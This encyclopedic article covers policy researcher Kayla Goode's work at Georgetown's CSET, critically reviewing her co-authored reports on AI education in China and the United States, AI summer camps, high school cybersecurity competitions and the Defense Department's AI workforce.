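# Kayla Goode: career and research at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

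## Education, career and role at CSET

Kayla Goode is a policy researcher who worked as a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies how new technologies affect national security. She co-wrote eleven publications published between August 2021 and March 2023, most of them about how countries train people to build and use artificial intelligence. Their subjects include American summer camps and high school cybersecurity contests, AI teaching in China, technical staff at the US Department of Defense, and the AI industries of Indonesia and Singapore.

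CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. The university opened it in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had earlier run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. CSET says it provides decision-makers with data-driven analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies. In a self-description reproduced by Altmetric, a company that tracks citations of research, the center calls its work nonpartisan and names the policy community as its audience. In their reports, Goode and her co-authors addressed most of their advice on the AI workforce to Congress and most of their advice on defense talent to the armed services.

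At CSET, she worked on the CyberAI Project, a research team focused on AI and cybersecurity, though most of her publications concern schools, universities and hiring. One report is directly about cybersecurity, and her work on Indonesia and Singapore touches on it.

### Education and earlier work

Goode has a B.A. in Peace and Conflict Studies from Colgate University and an M.A. in Security Studies from Georgetown, according to her staff profile on CSET's website. Before joining CSET, she worked as a consultant and built data visualizations for the Department of Commerce and the Department of Homeland Security. The profile omits the years of her degrees and the names of the consulting firm and projects.

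Neither degree is in education, computing or Asian studies, the fields she went on to write about, but security connects her degrees to her research. Her reports treat a shortage of trained people as a strategic weakness, and even a survey of children's summer camps ends by discussing US national security. The link to her consulting work is less clear. CSET lists a catalog of AI courses and programs that she worked on under data visualization, but seven people made it, and in the two briefs on China the authors thank a colleague, Farhana Hossain, for the graphics.

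### The work of a research analyst

The author notes in the 2021 reports list job titles but not duties. Goode, Dahlia Peterson and Luke Koslosky were research analysts. Diana Gehlhaus held the more senior post of research fellow, and Claire Perkins was a "semester research analyst", which a later note shows was a student position. The best evidence of their duties is each team's description of its methods.

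Much of Goode's work at CSET involved collecting information about AI education programs. Perkins and Goode (2021), in *U.S. AI Summer Camps*, explain that the decentralized American school system keeps no central record of these programs, so they searched the web state by state and listed each camp's host, location, age range, length and price. They put the list online for others to use. It then became part of the larger AI Education Catalog, which CSET published in October 2021 with the AI Education Project and which also covers curricula, after-school programs, contests, scholarships and federal initiatives. CSET researchers spent four months surveying the available programs, according to a press article, *Soon, parents all over the world will be asking their adult kids*. Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues (2021) used the catalog as part of the evidence for their recommendations in *U.S.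 AI Workforce*. Goode was on all three teams, so she took part in the work from the web search through to the policy recommendations.

Other projects relied mostly on existing documents and data. For *AI Education in China and the United States*, Peterson, Goode and Gehlhaus (2021) used Chinese education plans, official statistics and translations, along with U.S. federal and state figures, nonprofit reports and company material. They warn that the two countries define and sort their data differently, which makes uniform comparison difficult. For *Indonesia's AI Promise in Perspective*, Goode and Kim (2021) used published rankings, surveys, company announcements and press reports.

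Three of the teams also conducted interviews. For the workforce recommendations, Gehlhaus and colleagues spoke with selected companies engaged in AI about recruiting and keeping staff. For *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (2021), Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues interviewed 31 experts in the armed services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They used software to code the answers by theme and compared them with federal personnel records. For *U.S. High School Cybersecurity Competitions* (2022), Goode, Crawford and Back interviewed 12 coaches and mentors from 10 schools, according to CSET's summary. Of all the reports, this one is closest to the CyberAI Project's stated subject.

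In the acknowledgments of five of the six 2021 reports, the authors thank Igor Mikolic-Torreira for feedback. CSET's *Our Team* identifies him as the center's first Director of Analysis. In three reports they thank Catherine Aiken, now CSET's director of data science and research. They also credit editors and copy editors by name. An analyst's draft therefore went through a senior reader, several subject readers and an editorial desk, so the published wording may not be entirely the analyst's own.

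### Co-authors and publications

Gehlhaus was Goode's most frequent collaborator. They share five publications, and Gehlhaus also commented on the drafts about summer camps and Indonesia. Gehlhaus had trained in policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School and worked on "the intersection of tech and talent", according to CSET's *Securing Tomorrow’s AI Workforce*. The workforce research was Gehlhaus's program before Goode's first credit on it. Gehlhaus and Santiago Mutis published a study of the supply of American AI workers in January 2021, and the recommendations Goode helped write that October were the last of a three-part series. Goode also worked on the defense report with Ron Hodge and Jonathan Rotner of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

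Peterson was Goode's partner on China research. The two worked with Gehlhaus to write the comparison of AI teaching in China and the United States and a companion paper on the countries' school systems, *Education in China and the United States*. Peterson also worked on China without Goode, including on a study of science doctorates that CSET released in August 2021. Peterson and Goode later wrote an opinion piece for *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper.

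The pattern was different with Perkins because Goode was the staff member and Perkins the student, but Perkins is listed first on the summer camp brief. CSET's *Claire Perkins* lists that brief, the catalog and the workforce recommendations, all of which Goode co-wrote.

Heeu Millie Kim worked with Goode on Southeast Asia. They condensed part of their Indonesia brief into *Why Indonesia's Youth Hold the Key to its Tech Sector Progress*, an article on education and training for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. Kim also co-authored the Singapore report, as did Melissa Deng. Deng had earlier given editorial help on Goode's work, for which she is thanked in five of the 2021 reports. CSET's *Summary of "Examining Singapore's AI Progress"* lists Deng as the contact for the report.

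The table lists all eleven publications. CSET uses "data brief" for a short report built on a dataset, and "issue brief" for one that analyzes a policy question, mostly from documents and published statistics. Two dates are estimates based on CSET's profile of Goode, which lists publications from newest to oldest. Their order suggests that the Council on Foreign Relations article appeared in about October 2021 and the opinion piece between that month and July 2022.

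| Date | Publication | Kind | Goode's co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | *U.S. AI Summer Camps* | Data brief | Claire Perkins |
| August 2021 | *Indonesia’s AI Promise in Perspective* | Issue brief | Heeu Millie Kim |
| September 2021 | *AI Education in China and the United States* | Issue brief | Dahlia Peterson, Diana Gehlhaus |
| September 2021 | *Education in China and the United States* | Companion brief | Dahlia Peterson, Diana Gehlhaus |
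| September 2021 | *The DOD’s Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* | Policy brief, with MITRE | Diana Gehlhaus, Ron Hodge, Luke Koslosky, Jonathan Rotner |
| October 2021 | *U.S. AI Workforce* | Policy brief | Diana Gehlhaus, Luke Koslosky, Claire Perkins |
| October 2021 | AI Education Catalog | Online catalog, with the AI Education Project | Claire Perkins, Diana Gehlhaus, Jennifer Melot, Ehrik Aldana, Grace Doerfler, Gayani Gamage |
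| About October 2021 | *Why Indonesia’s Youth Hold the Key to its Tech Sector Progress* | Article, Council on Foreign Relations | Heeu Millie Kim |
| October 2021 to July 2022 | Opinion piece in *The Hill* | Newspaper commentary | Dahlia Peterson |
| July 2022 | *U.S. High School Cybersecurity Competitions* | Issue brief | Ali Crawford, Christopher Back |
| March 2023 | *Examining Singapore’s AI Progress* | CSET report | Heeu Millie Kim, Melissa Deng |

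The eleven titles represent about six separate pieces of research, judged by subject and evidence. The catalog used the camp data, and the workforce recommendations drew on the catalog. The Council on Foreign Relations article repeats passages of the Indonesia brief almost word for word, and the two China briefs share a paragraph on student numbers. Most of the research was published within a three-month period in 2021, but the release dates don't show how long the work took.

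### Dates at CSET and later career

CSET gives no start or end date for Goode, so her time there can only be estimated from her publications. She was a research analyst by August 2021 and very probably by that spring, when she and Perkins searched for summer camps. The defense team was collecting employment data from LinkedIn as early as December 2020, but there is no evidence that Goode was involved at that stage.

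The end of Goode's time at CSET is harder to date than the start. Her last known publication is the Singapore report, from March 2023. CSET's summary of the report mentions the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House issued in October 2022, so someone on the team was still writing or revising after that. That person may not have been Goode, and think tanks sometimes publish work by people who have already left.

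Goode did not co-write *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner, 2023), the October 2023 sequel to the defense report. Her absence doesn't show that she had left CSET, because Koslosky was also missing from the author list and was still at the center in July 2026. Goode was not on the staff list by then, and CSET counts her among its alumni. Her CSET profile is only partly updated, as it states that she "was" a research analyst at the center but "works" on the CyberAI Project. Of her coauthors, only Koslosky and Crawford remained on the staff list in 2026, both promoted to senior research analyst.

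Goode's CSET profile and author notes list no later post, and she has no known publications on these subjects after March 2023.

### Joint authorship

Goode co-wrote all of this work, which limits what anyone can say about her own opinions. The 2021 reports use "we" throughout, and their author notes do not list individual contributions. A reader cannot tell who drafted the AI workforce recommendations, who chose the price bands for the summer camps, or whether one author objected to a line the others wanted. In the Indonesia brief, the two authors take sole responsibility for its views, which distinguishes their views from their reviewers' but not from each other's. The defense report is even less of a personal statement, since CSET and MITRE jointly hold the copyright.

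Goode is listed first on the Indonesia brief and the cybersecurity competitions report, third of four on the workforce recommendations, and fourth of five on the defense report. The names are not in alphabetical order (Perkins precedes Goode, and Peterson precedes both Goode and Gehlhaus), so the order presumably reflects who led. If so, the Indonesia and competitions reports are better guides to her interests than the defense report, though this is a guess, since none of the reports explains the order.

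In their comparison of China and the United States, Peterson and her co-authors expressly made no policy recommendations for American schools. In *The Hill*, however, Goode and Peterson argued that the country has to teach AI to its own students to keep up with China's supply of skilled people, and called for federal, state and local governments to work on it with nonprofits, universities and industry. Commentary usually reflects an author's own convictions more closely than a research brief does, so it is reasonable to think that Goode believed this. The view is equally Peterson's, and nothing published distinguishes Goode's position from hers.

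In 2021, Goode and Kim urged Washington to help guide Indonesia's AI development, partly to limit Chinese influence. In their 2023 report with Deng, they advised the United States not to treat Singapore as an instrument in its competition with China. Goode may have changed her mind, but the difference could as easily come from Singapore's different foreign policy, the addition of Deng as a co-author, or events in the nineteen months between the reports.

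## Comparing AI education in China and the United States

Peterson and colleagues published two briefs in September 2021. In the main one, they compared how China and the United States teach AI from primary school to the doctorate, and asked what the differences mean for the competition over AI talent. In the other, they described who runs and pays for schools in each country. They concluded that China can spread AI teaching faster and that American schools have more room to experiment, but that both countries could end up with very uneven results. They had much better evidence on what governments ordered and universities opened than on what students learned.

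Peterson and colleagues warn that Chinese and American data are hard to compare, and their degree figures are an example. They report that science and engineering accounted for 59 percent of doctorates and 41 percent of master's degrees in China in 2019, against about 16 percent of American graduate degrees, a figure that combines the two levels. Their American doctoral totals also include law and medical degrees, which would lower the share in science and engineering. China probably trains a larger proportion of its graduate students in these fields, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

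CSET also misstates American school spending in the companion, putting it at $832 million for 2018–19, which would be less than $17 for each of the country's fifty million pupils. It presumably meant $832 billion.

### China's national program

China's cabinet, the State Council, called for AI training at every level of education in its New Generation AI Development Plan, issued in July 2017. In January 2018 the Ministry of Education added AI, big data and the Internet of Things to the high school information technology curriculum. Students who entered high school that fall had to study some AI in a compulsory information technology course.

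The requirement was for students to learn to encode, collect, analyze and visualize data, and to write simple algorithms in a programming language, often Python. An American school would probably call much of this computer science, so the contrast between Chinese AI teaching and American computer science is partly a difference in labels. The ministry's standards apply to "general", or academic, high schools. In the companion, CSET counts 24.1 million students in academic high schools and 15.8 million in vocational ones, so about two-fifths of students at that level fell outside the requirement.

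Peterson and colleagues cite a Chinese press article from January 2018 for both the content of the course and the claim that Beijing and two provinces were adding Python to the gaokao, the college entrance exam. The article appeared months before the first students started, so it is evidence of the plan but only weak evidence of what was taught.

Younger children had no such requirement. Some primary schools offered introductory Python and access to robots, drones and 3D printers. In late 2020, authorities in Shandong and Beijing began giving awards to schools that did this well. Ten schools in Shandong and 21 institutions in Beijing, including a science museum, received awards. Chinese education consultants complained that the material was too hard for young children and that teachers lacked training.

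According to the brief, some Chinese universities taught AI as a concentration within computer science before 2019. In March 2019 the ministry approved 35 universities to offer AI as a four-year engineering degree with a standard curriculum. It approved 180 more in February 2020 and another 130 in March 2021, for a total of 345.

At least 34 universities had also set up AI institutes, most of them in 2017 and 2018. The institutes vary far more than the degree does. They work on subjects from medical imaging to unmanned vehicles, and many train both undergraduates and graduate students. Peterson and colleagues took the count largely from lists that Chinese technology news sites compiled in 2018. Half of the 34 won approval for the AI major in 2019 or 2020, so they are counted in both totals.

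Companies helped build much of China's AI education. The voice recognition firm iFlytek and Tencent's cloud division co-founded institutes, and Baidu signed at least nine university partnerships between 2018 and 2021. The American firms Cisco, IBM and Microsoft belonged to an alliance of companies and universities that China's education ministry supported, and Microsoft's research lab in Beijing said its seminars had helped more than 500 AI teachers.

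### The American patchwork

The United States has no equivalent program because the federal government has no power to order one. States set curriculum standards and license teachers, and about 18,200 school districts run the schools. The federal government supplies around 8 percent of school funding.

In 2020, 47 percent of U.S. public high schools taught computer science, up from 35 percent in 2018. Peterson and colleagues take these figures from Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes the subject. The share ranged from 89 percent in Arkansas to 19 percent in Minnesota. Twenty-two states had policies to give every high school student access to a computer science course, and nine of those extended the policy to younger children.

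The 47 percent figure can't be compared directly with China's national requirement. It counts American schools that offer a computer science course, whether or not the course touches on AI and however few students take it. The authors don't say how many Chinese schools follow the requirement.

Dedicated AI teaching in American schools was rare. Peterson and colleagues found at least two public schools with their own AI curricula. Seckinger High School in Gwinnett County, Georgia, planned to teach coding, machine learning, data science and ethics, with a matching program for the younger grades that feed into it. The North Carolina School of Science and Mathematics had announced a program on designing and using AI. Elsewhere, teachers relied on nonprofits and companies for materials. Some of these focused on programming, and others on art or the social effects of AI.

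Counting only AI majors understates the strength of AI education at American universities. Most taught AI as a specialization within computer science, as Stanford and Caltech did, so a student could get thorough training in AI without appearing in any count of AI degrees. The number of undergraduate AI courses roughly doubled in four years, according to the *AI Index Report*, a Stanford survey cited in the paper.

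### Central and local control

Peterson and colleagues base their main argument on this difference in who decides. China's ministry can introduce a subject to millions of students within months and enlist companies to help teach it. But schools and universities may rush out "shoddy" courses to join an "AI gold rush", especially where money is short. American districts can try different approaches and fit them to local needs. However, good ideas spread slowly, many schools never try anything, and without common standards it is hard to tell which programs work.

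The case for China depends on whether the government can implement what it mandates. The authors think it could, citing the country's progress in hypersonics and biotechnology over twenty years. The comparison is weak, because a government can advance hypersonics with a few well-funded laboratories, but teaching AI everywhere takes competent teachers in every district. The authors do make their prediction conditional on quality control reaching poor regions, which they call a "tall order".

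The case for the United States has a similar gap. Peterson and colleagues suggest that freedom to experiment has long contributed to American innovation, but they do not show that it has improved AI teaching. That freedom helps only if someone evaluates the experiments and others copy the successful ones, and the researchers found little sign of either.

China's system is also partly decentralized, according to the companion brief. Provinces write their own curricula within national guidelines, subject to the ministry's approval, and local governments pay most of the cost. American schools also depend mainly on state and local money, so poor areas in both countries have less to spend on a new and expensive subject, regardless of who decided that their schools should teach it.

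In China, the household registration system, or *hukou*, makes this worse. It ties public benefits to the place where a family is registered, so young people with rural registration find it very difficult to continue past the nine compulsory years. Many therefore drop out before the high school AI course begins. Rural schools also have more students per teacher and lose good teachers to richer cities. The government has sent graduates to teach in rural schools for three years and required city teachers to spend short periods there.

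American schools struggle to hire computer science teachers because industry pays better. Rural teachers often already teach several subjects and may have no time for another. The Computer Science Teachers Association described certification in the field as "confused, disparate and sometimes absurd".

The authors are more confident about ethics teaching than their evidence allows. They count ethical and academic freedom as a lasting American advantage, and note that a high school textbook from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, leaves out data privacy, censorship and fake news. They worry that companies involved in surveillance may bias how students see the technology. This concern is reasonable but rests on one textbook, which SenseTime said about a hundred schools were piloting. China's official course goals did include AI safety and ethics, along with obedience to relevant laws. For the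 United States, the authors mostly cite federally funded research institutes and White House guidance to federal agencies, neither of which shows what American students learn about ethics.

### From programs to talent

A new degree program adds to a country's talent only if students enroll, learn something useful and then work in the field. The brief covers program openings in detail but has almost nothing on enrollment, learning or employment.

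Peterson and colleagues repeatedly call AI China's "most popular new major", which is true by the number of universities that added it. In 2021, 130 did so, compared with 84 for intelligent manufacturing and 62 for data science. In one sentence they also call AI the country's "most studied field", which is a claim about students, but they cite the same *China Daily* article and give no enrollment figures.

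The claim about students is also implausible. In 2021 the major was two years old, and the 345 universities were about 27 percent of the Chinese institutions that granted bachelor's degrees. If each had admitted 100 AI students a year, the total would have been 34,500, compared with about eight million graduates a year across the system. The ranking of new majors also changes from year to year. In 2025 universities applied most often to add low-altitude technology, with 120 applications, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai universities to add 21 new undergraduate majors* (2025).

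In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which advises Congress, Peterson (2023) updated the counts to 440 universities with the major and more than 50 institutes. The first 35 programs were about to produce their first graduates that spring, and universities often did not publish enrollment. The 95 universities that added the major in 2022 were mainly lower-tier, including vocational colleges in rural areas, with a few exceptions such as Peking University. This fits the worry about quality in the 2021 brief, though a university's rank is only indirect evidence of how well it teaches AI.

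Peterson also cited severe labor shortages. In 2020, China's labor ministry estimated that the country had one qualified person for every ten openings for AI engineers and technicians. That estimate came before anyone had graduated with the new degree, so it helps explain why China created the programs but is not evidence of whether they worked.

By 2026, more than 600 universities in China had AI programs, and at least 90 of the country's elite universities had AI schools or colleges, according to Zou's *Universities cater to AI study demand* (2026). Southeast University planned to admit 600 more students that year, and leading universities concentrated their new places in AI and other strategic fields, according to China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026).

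However, counting approvals can overstate how many programs last. Across all subjects, Chinese universities added 10,200 majors in the last five-year plan period and closed or suspended 12,200, according to education ministry figures in *During the period of the "14th Five-Year Plan", the extent of adjustments* (2026). None of these numbers measures how well AI graduates are trained or what jobs they get, the evidence most important to the argument about talent.

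The brief's national security argument has the same weakness. The "Seven Sons of National Defense" are seven universities under China's industry ministry whose core mission is to support defense research. All seven had approval to offer the AI major by 2021, and about half had AI institutes. Earlier CSET research found that three-quarters of the graduates recruited by state-owned defense companies came from these universities, so Peterson and colleagues are concerned that people with AI skills go directly into defense work.

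The concern is plausible, but the statistic measures where defense companies find their recruits, not the share of Seven Sons graduates who take defense jobs, which could be much smaller. It also could not include graduates with the new AI degree, because there were none yet. The brief offers a more concrete example in Microsoft's research lab, which helped create an AI course at Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons.

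A December 2019 CSET study by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues found that 91 percent of top Chinese students with American AI doctorates were still in the United States five years after graduating. Peterson and colleagues use this figure to argue that the United States can draw on talent from abroad, including from China, even if its own schools lag.

The figure is a good reason to doubt that the country with more AI programs will end up with more experts. But it covers people five years after graduation, observed no later than 2019, so they had graduated by about 2014, before China's AI push and later tensions between the two governments. It also covers only a small elite and has little bearing on the supply of technicians and ordinary engineers, or on whether top students will keep coming.

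### The opinion piece in The Hill

Goode and Peterson set out their recommendations in *The US can compete with China in AI education*, published in The Hill. CSET's notice of the piece is undated, but the text suggests that it dates from late 2021 or early 2022. It gives 345 as the current number of universities with the AI major, so it was probably written before the 2022 approvals raised the number to 440. It also puts the share of high schools offering computer science at 51 percent, up from 47 percent in the brief.

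Their two priorities are coordination and investment. They suggest that the White House's National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office could coordinate national education and training policy, while states and communities test programs and expand those that work. Congress could pay for hands-on AI learning and teacher training, and states could help more teachers qualify in computer science. They also want shared ways to assess results, because a successful local program may never spread without them.

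Goode and Peterson say explicitly that the American system should not operate like China's. They cite Rhode Island, where the state education department worked with private universities and nonprofits on computer science. The number of Advanced Placement computer science exams, which can earn students college credit, rose 17-fold after 2016. They acknowledge that exam-takers were still a small fraction of students. The growth shows that a state can expand a subject without a national mandate, though it started from a low base and concerns computer science more than AI.

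The op-ed in The Hill is more urgent in tone than the brief. The authors write that China's rollout "dramatically" eclipses American efforts, though they concede that it is too early to judge its quality. They also omit the 91 percent figure and immigration. The op-ed therefore makes the contest seem to depend almost entirely on schools and universities at home, whereas the brief treats foreign talent as one of America's main strengths.

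### Policy since the briefs

China has continued to extend AI teaching to younger children. From the fall of 2025, Beijing required its schools to teach at least eight class hours of AI a year, either as a separate course or within other subjects, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025). That is a modest amount, enough for an introduction. *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou, 2025) reported that more than 1,400 schools would take part and that Beijing was the first provincial-level region to make such teaching compulsory. The city's curriculum outline covers ethics and social responsibility, according to Yang's *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (2025), so the SenseTime textbook is no longer enough to show what Chinese pupils learn.

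In April 2026 the national government announced a plan for AI education at all levels by 2030. On November 30 the education ministry followed with a framework for assessing students' AI literacy, with separate goals for primary, junior high and senior high school. Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026) reports that an official warned schools against turning the assessment into another exam. Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) reports that the ministry also acknowledged that goals had been unclear and teachers had lacked guidance. This admission, eight years after the high school requirement took effect, supports the brief's view that classroom practice can lag well behind a central order.

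In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on AI education on April 23, 2025. He created a White House task force, ordered a national AI challenge for students and teachers, and told agencies to seek partnerships with companies and nonprofits on online teaching materials. He also told the education secretary to give AI priority in existing grants for teacher training. The order's text, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* in the Federal Register (2025), does not impose a mandate on every school, although some accounts, including *Can the U.S. Catch China with Its New K-12 AI Education Mandate?*, say it does.

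The order's approach to coordination resembles what Goode and Peterson had proposed, although nothing indicates that their article influenced it. It does less on funding than they wanted, because it redirects existing programs and depends on money that Congress has already approved or may approve later. It includes research on AI in education but no shared measures for comparing state programs. It also mixes teaching students how AI works with using AI for tutoring and administration.

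The two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that Los Angeles barred all students from using it on district devices for the school year. New York imposed a one-year moratorium for students through eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

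These limits mainly concern using AI, while the 2021 briefs are about learning how it works. A class can study data, algorithms and bias without using a chatbot. New York introduced two 45-minute lessons a year for high school students on what AI is, its risks and its effects on careers, and it made exceptions for career programs such as computer science. That hour and a half a year is still far less than Beijing's minimum. Students who cannot try the tools at school may also find some of the material harder to understand.

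Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that children from richer families would learn to use AI anyway and poorer children would lose out. That is close to the brief's concern about gaps under local control. New York has also changed course repeatedly. It blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022, then set up an office to promote AI in schools, and restricted the technology again under a new mayor and chancellor. Peterson and colleagues argued in 2021 that American AI education would work best if it stayed consistent from one election to the next.

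## Summer camps, cybersecurity competitions and the US AI workforce

Few American schools taught AI in 2021, so summer camps were one of the only places some children could try it. Perkins and Goode made the first count of these camps for their August 2021 data brief and found 447 in 48 states. Companies ran most of them, and about half cost more than $750. The brief is a good guide to the camps available, but it has almost nothing on who attended or what they learned.

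### Counting the camps

Perkins and Goode searched the web first for programs from leading AI and education organizations, then for state initiatives, and finally state by state, using phrases such as "computer science summer camps".

A program had to meet six criteria. It had to run between May and August, take more than a few hours a week, and be more than one-on-one tutoring or a single class. Most activities had to be live, not online modules that children complete in their own time. The host had to market the program as a summer camp and advertise AI, machine learning, robotics or computer science as part of the curriculum.

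That last criterion makes the count much broader than the phrase "AI summer camp" suggests, since a week of Lego robotics or coding in Minecraft qualifies. Perkins and Goode chose these subjects because they are closer to AI than mathematics or engineering in general, which is reasonable for a first survey. But the total doesn't show how many camps taught children anything about how AI works.

Eight states (California, New York, Texas, Colorado, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, Washington and Virginia) had 53 percent of the camps but only about 40 percent of the school-age children. They therefore had about 1.7 times as many camps per school-age child as the rest of the country.

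The gap is real, but smaller than "half the camps in eight states" suggests. Perkins and Goode also call the camps "heavily concentrated" in California, New York and Texas, but those states had 30 percent of the camps and more than a quarter of the US population. Quartz, a business news site, reported that the states with the most camps per person were Alaska, Vermont, Colorado, Utah, South Dakota and Massachusetts. Of these, only Colorado and Massachusetts are among the eight states with half the camps. Alaska had six camps and South Dakota three, so one camp more or less would change their rates a lot.

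Prices ranged from nothing to the $6,010 that Columbia University charged for a three-week course. About 10 percent of camps were free and 49 percent cost more than $750. About a third cost between $700 and $900, the most common price range, so moving the $750 threshold slightly could change the 49 percent figure considerably. These figures also don't account for camp length, which ranged from two days to nine weeks, so a price per day would have been more informative. Still, the typical camp lasted five days, and $750 for a week is more than many families can pay.

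One company, iD Tech, ran 148 of the camps, a third of the total. The next largest provider, PlanetBravo, ran 20. The map of camps therefore partly reflects where iD Tech chose to operate. The company said it worked with about 50,000 students a year. Even if all of them were American and studying AI, they would be roughly one in every thousand US pupils.

Perkins and Goode acknowledge that school districts and small organizations may run camps without advertising them online. Such camps are probably cheaper and closer to home than commercial ones, so the brief may overstate the barriers of cost and distance. The search covered camps scheduled for 2020 as well as 2021, and some websites were out of date, so the evidence does not support Quartz's report that at least 447 camps had opened "this year".

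The authors leave attendance, course quality and students' later education to future research. Without that information, their claim that early exposure to AI will help build a domestic talent pool is only a hypothesis. Children whose parents pay for a week of robotics camp may well have pursued technical careers anyway.

### The AI Education Catalog

CSET's *AI Education Catalog* also lists the camps among its about 650 programs. Users can search by location, type, host and audience, and filter for programs that are free or aimed at groups underrepresented in science and technology.

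In the workforce recommendations published that same month, Gehlhaus and colleagues report that the search found 91 after-school programs, of which 65 were virtual and 29 were free. It also found 51 curricula for teachers, of which 42 were virtual and 21 were free. Distance matters less for these than for camps, but students need a computer and a fast internet connection.

The published numbers differ somewhat. The category totals in the workforce report add up to more than 750 before counting scholarships, compared with about 650 in the catalog. The report lists camps in 49 states, 47 free camps and a top price of $7,375, while the August brief lists 48 states, 42 free camps and a top price of $6,010. Both give a total of 447 camps. The differences are too small to affect the argument, but they show how much a hand-built list depends on when someone checked it and how they counted.

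CSET and its partner, the AI Education Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI literacy, had planned to keep the catalog updated. However, Perkins, Gehlhaus and colleagues (2021) give October 19, 2021, as the date of its last update, so it appears not to have been revised since its publication. It lists programs that existed a year before ChatGPT was released. Prices, dates and hosts change each season, so a parent looking for a current program would have to check every entry.

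### Cybersecurity competitions

In 2022 Goode and colleagues studied two of the largest cybersecurity competitions for high school students, CyberPatriot and picoCTF. In CyberPatriot, which the Air Force Association runs, teams find and fix security flaws in a simulated computer system while keeping its services working. In picoCTF, from Carnegie Mellon University, students solve puzzles in areas such as cryptography and digital forensics to recover hidden pieces of text called flags.

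The authors identified 24 schools, 18 public and six private, that had done especially well between 2018 and 2020. All 24 offered several computer science courses. At the public schools, an average of 51 percent of students took Advanced Placement courses, compared with about 17 percent nationally. The median household income in the schools' counties was $80,264, against $62,843 for the country.

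Goode and colleagues conclude that computer science courses are not necessarily tied to success in competitions, although every top school had them. They base this mainly on interviews, in which eight of the 12 educators said that earlier experience helped but was not necessary. One had coached middle school teams to national titles without a class in the subject. Three others said that starting without experience would be hard. Most likely, students can begin without a course, but reaching the top is easier at a well-equipped school.

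The study can't establish much more than that because it has no comparison group, such as schools that entered and lost or similar schools that never entered. It therefore can't separate the effect of courses from that of money or motivated parents. County income is also a crude measure of the income of a school's own families. Only four of the 24 top schools responded to interview requests, so the team made up the shortfall with schools from states that had few strong competitors.

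Their evidence on mentors is more consistent. Every educator stressed the need for a committed teacher and a supportive school or district, though some coaches had no background in computing. Seven mentioned access to good equipment. The picoCTF contest needs only a browser and an internet connection, while CyberPatriot recommends a fairly capable Windows computer, and school firewalls often interfere with it.

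The authors suggest more local and regional contests, so that schools can compete against others with similar resources before facing the national leaders. They also favor partnerships, such as one in which a strong school trained a team in Alaska. This is sensible advice that a district could try at low cost. CSET later cited the study in its *Comment to the Office of the National Cyber Director*, which called for better ways to measure the value of spending on cyber training.

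Goode and colleagues open their report by citing nearly 600,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the United States. They took the figure in January 2022 from CyberSeek, a website that tracks demand mainly through online job advertisements. Employers may advertise jobs even when qualified people are available, and the number is now almost five years old. CyberPatriot had about 11,000 high school participants in the 2021–22 season, or 0.07 percent of American high schoolers. If all of them had gone straight into cybersecurity jobs, they would have filled less than 2 percent of the openings.

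In a CyberPatriot survey, 502 of 3,242 current and former participants, or about 15 percent, were studying for a cybersecurity degree or already had one. That is a high share for such a narrow field, but the respondents were volunteers who had already chosen to enter a cybersecurity contest.

### AI talent in the Defense Department

In a September 2021 report with MITRE, Gehlhaus, Goode and three co-authors argue that the Pentagon already employs many people with relevant AI skills but fails to find or use them. The usual complaint is that it can't hire AI experts because it can't match private salaries.

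They define the department's AI workforce as the military and civilian staff who design, develop, test, implement, maintain or buy AI tools. This includes program managers and purchasing staff as well as programmers. No federal job code identifies AI work, so the team picked 12 civilian occupations that probably involve it, including computer science, several kinds of engineering, information technology management and contracting. About 157,000 people worked in these occupations in 2020, a fifth of the department's civilians. Their number had grown by 12 percent since 2016, and the number of computer scientists had grown by 29 percent.

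The 157,000 figure is a count of people in occupations where the department could look for AI talent, not of AI experts. Gehlhaus and colleagues use it to dispute the claim that the department lacks specialists, but it is weak evidence for that. They say they cannot tell how many of these people have AI skills, and most contracting officers and mechanical engineers presumably have few.

The interviews have a similar problem. The researchers told people their hypothesis, that the department had more AI talent than it realized, and asked whether it "resonated". Everyone they asked agreed, but asking this way invites agreement, particularly from people whose own skills may have gone unnoticed. The sample was also uneven, with 12 people from the Army and four from the Navy, even though the Navy had by far the most civilians in the 12 occupations.

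The interviews are more convincing on how the department wastes talent. Some civilian specialists didn't know their formal job category. Officers change assignments every two or three years, often before they can use new technical training. Enlisted members taught themselves to code but found few chances to use the skill. The Army's deadline for approving candidates for university courses fell after the universities' application deadlines. The department could fix some of these problems without hiring anyone.

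The report makes 15 recommendations, including that each service write an AI workforce strategy, list its technical jobs and build a searchable database of skills. Enlisted members should get more technical assignments, and specialists should be able to reach senior rank without following the usual command path. The services should also use the same job codes, but each could otherwise manage AI talent in its own way.

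Two years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department still could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that require AI skills. Gehlhaus and colleagues found in their 2023 follow-up that the services were at different stages but shared problems with people, processes and technology. Both findings support the diagnosis that the talent is hidden, but neither shows that there is enough of it.

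### Recommendations for the national workforce

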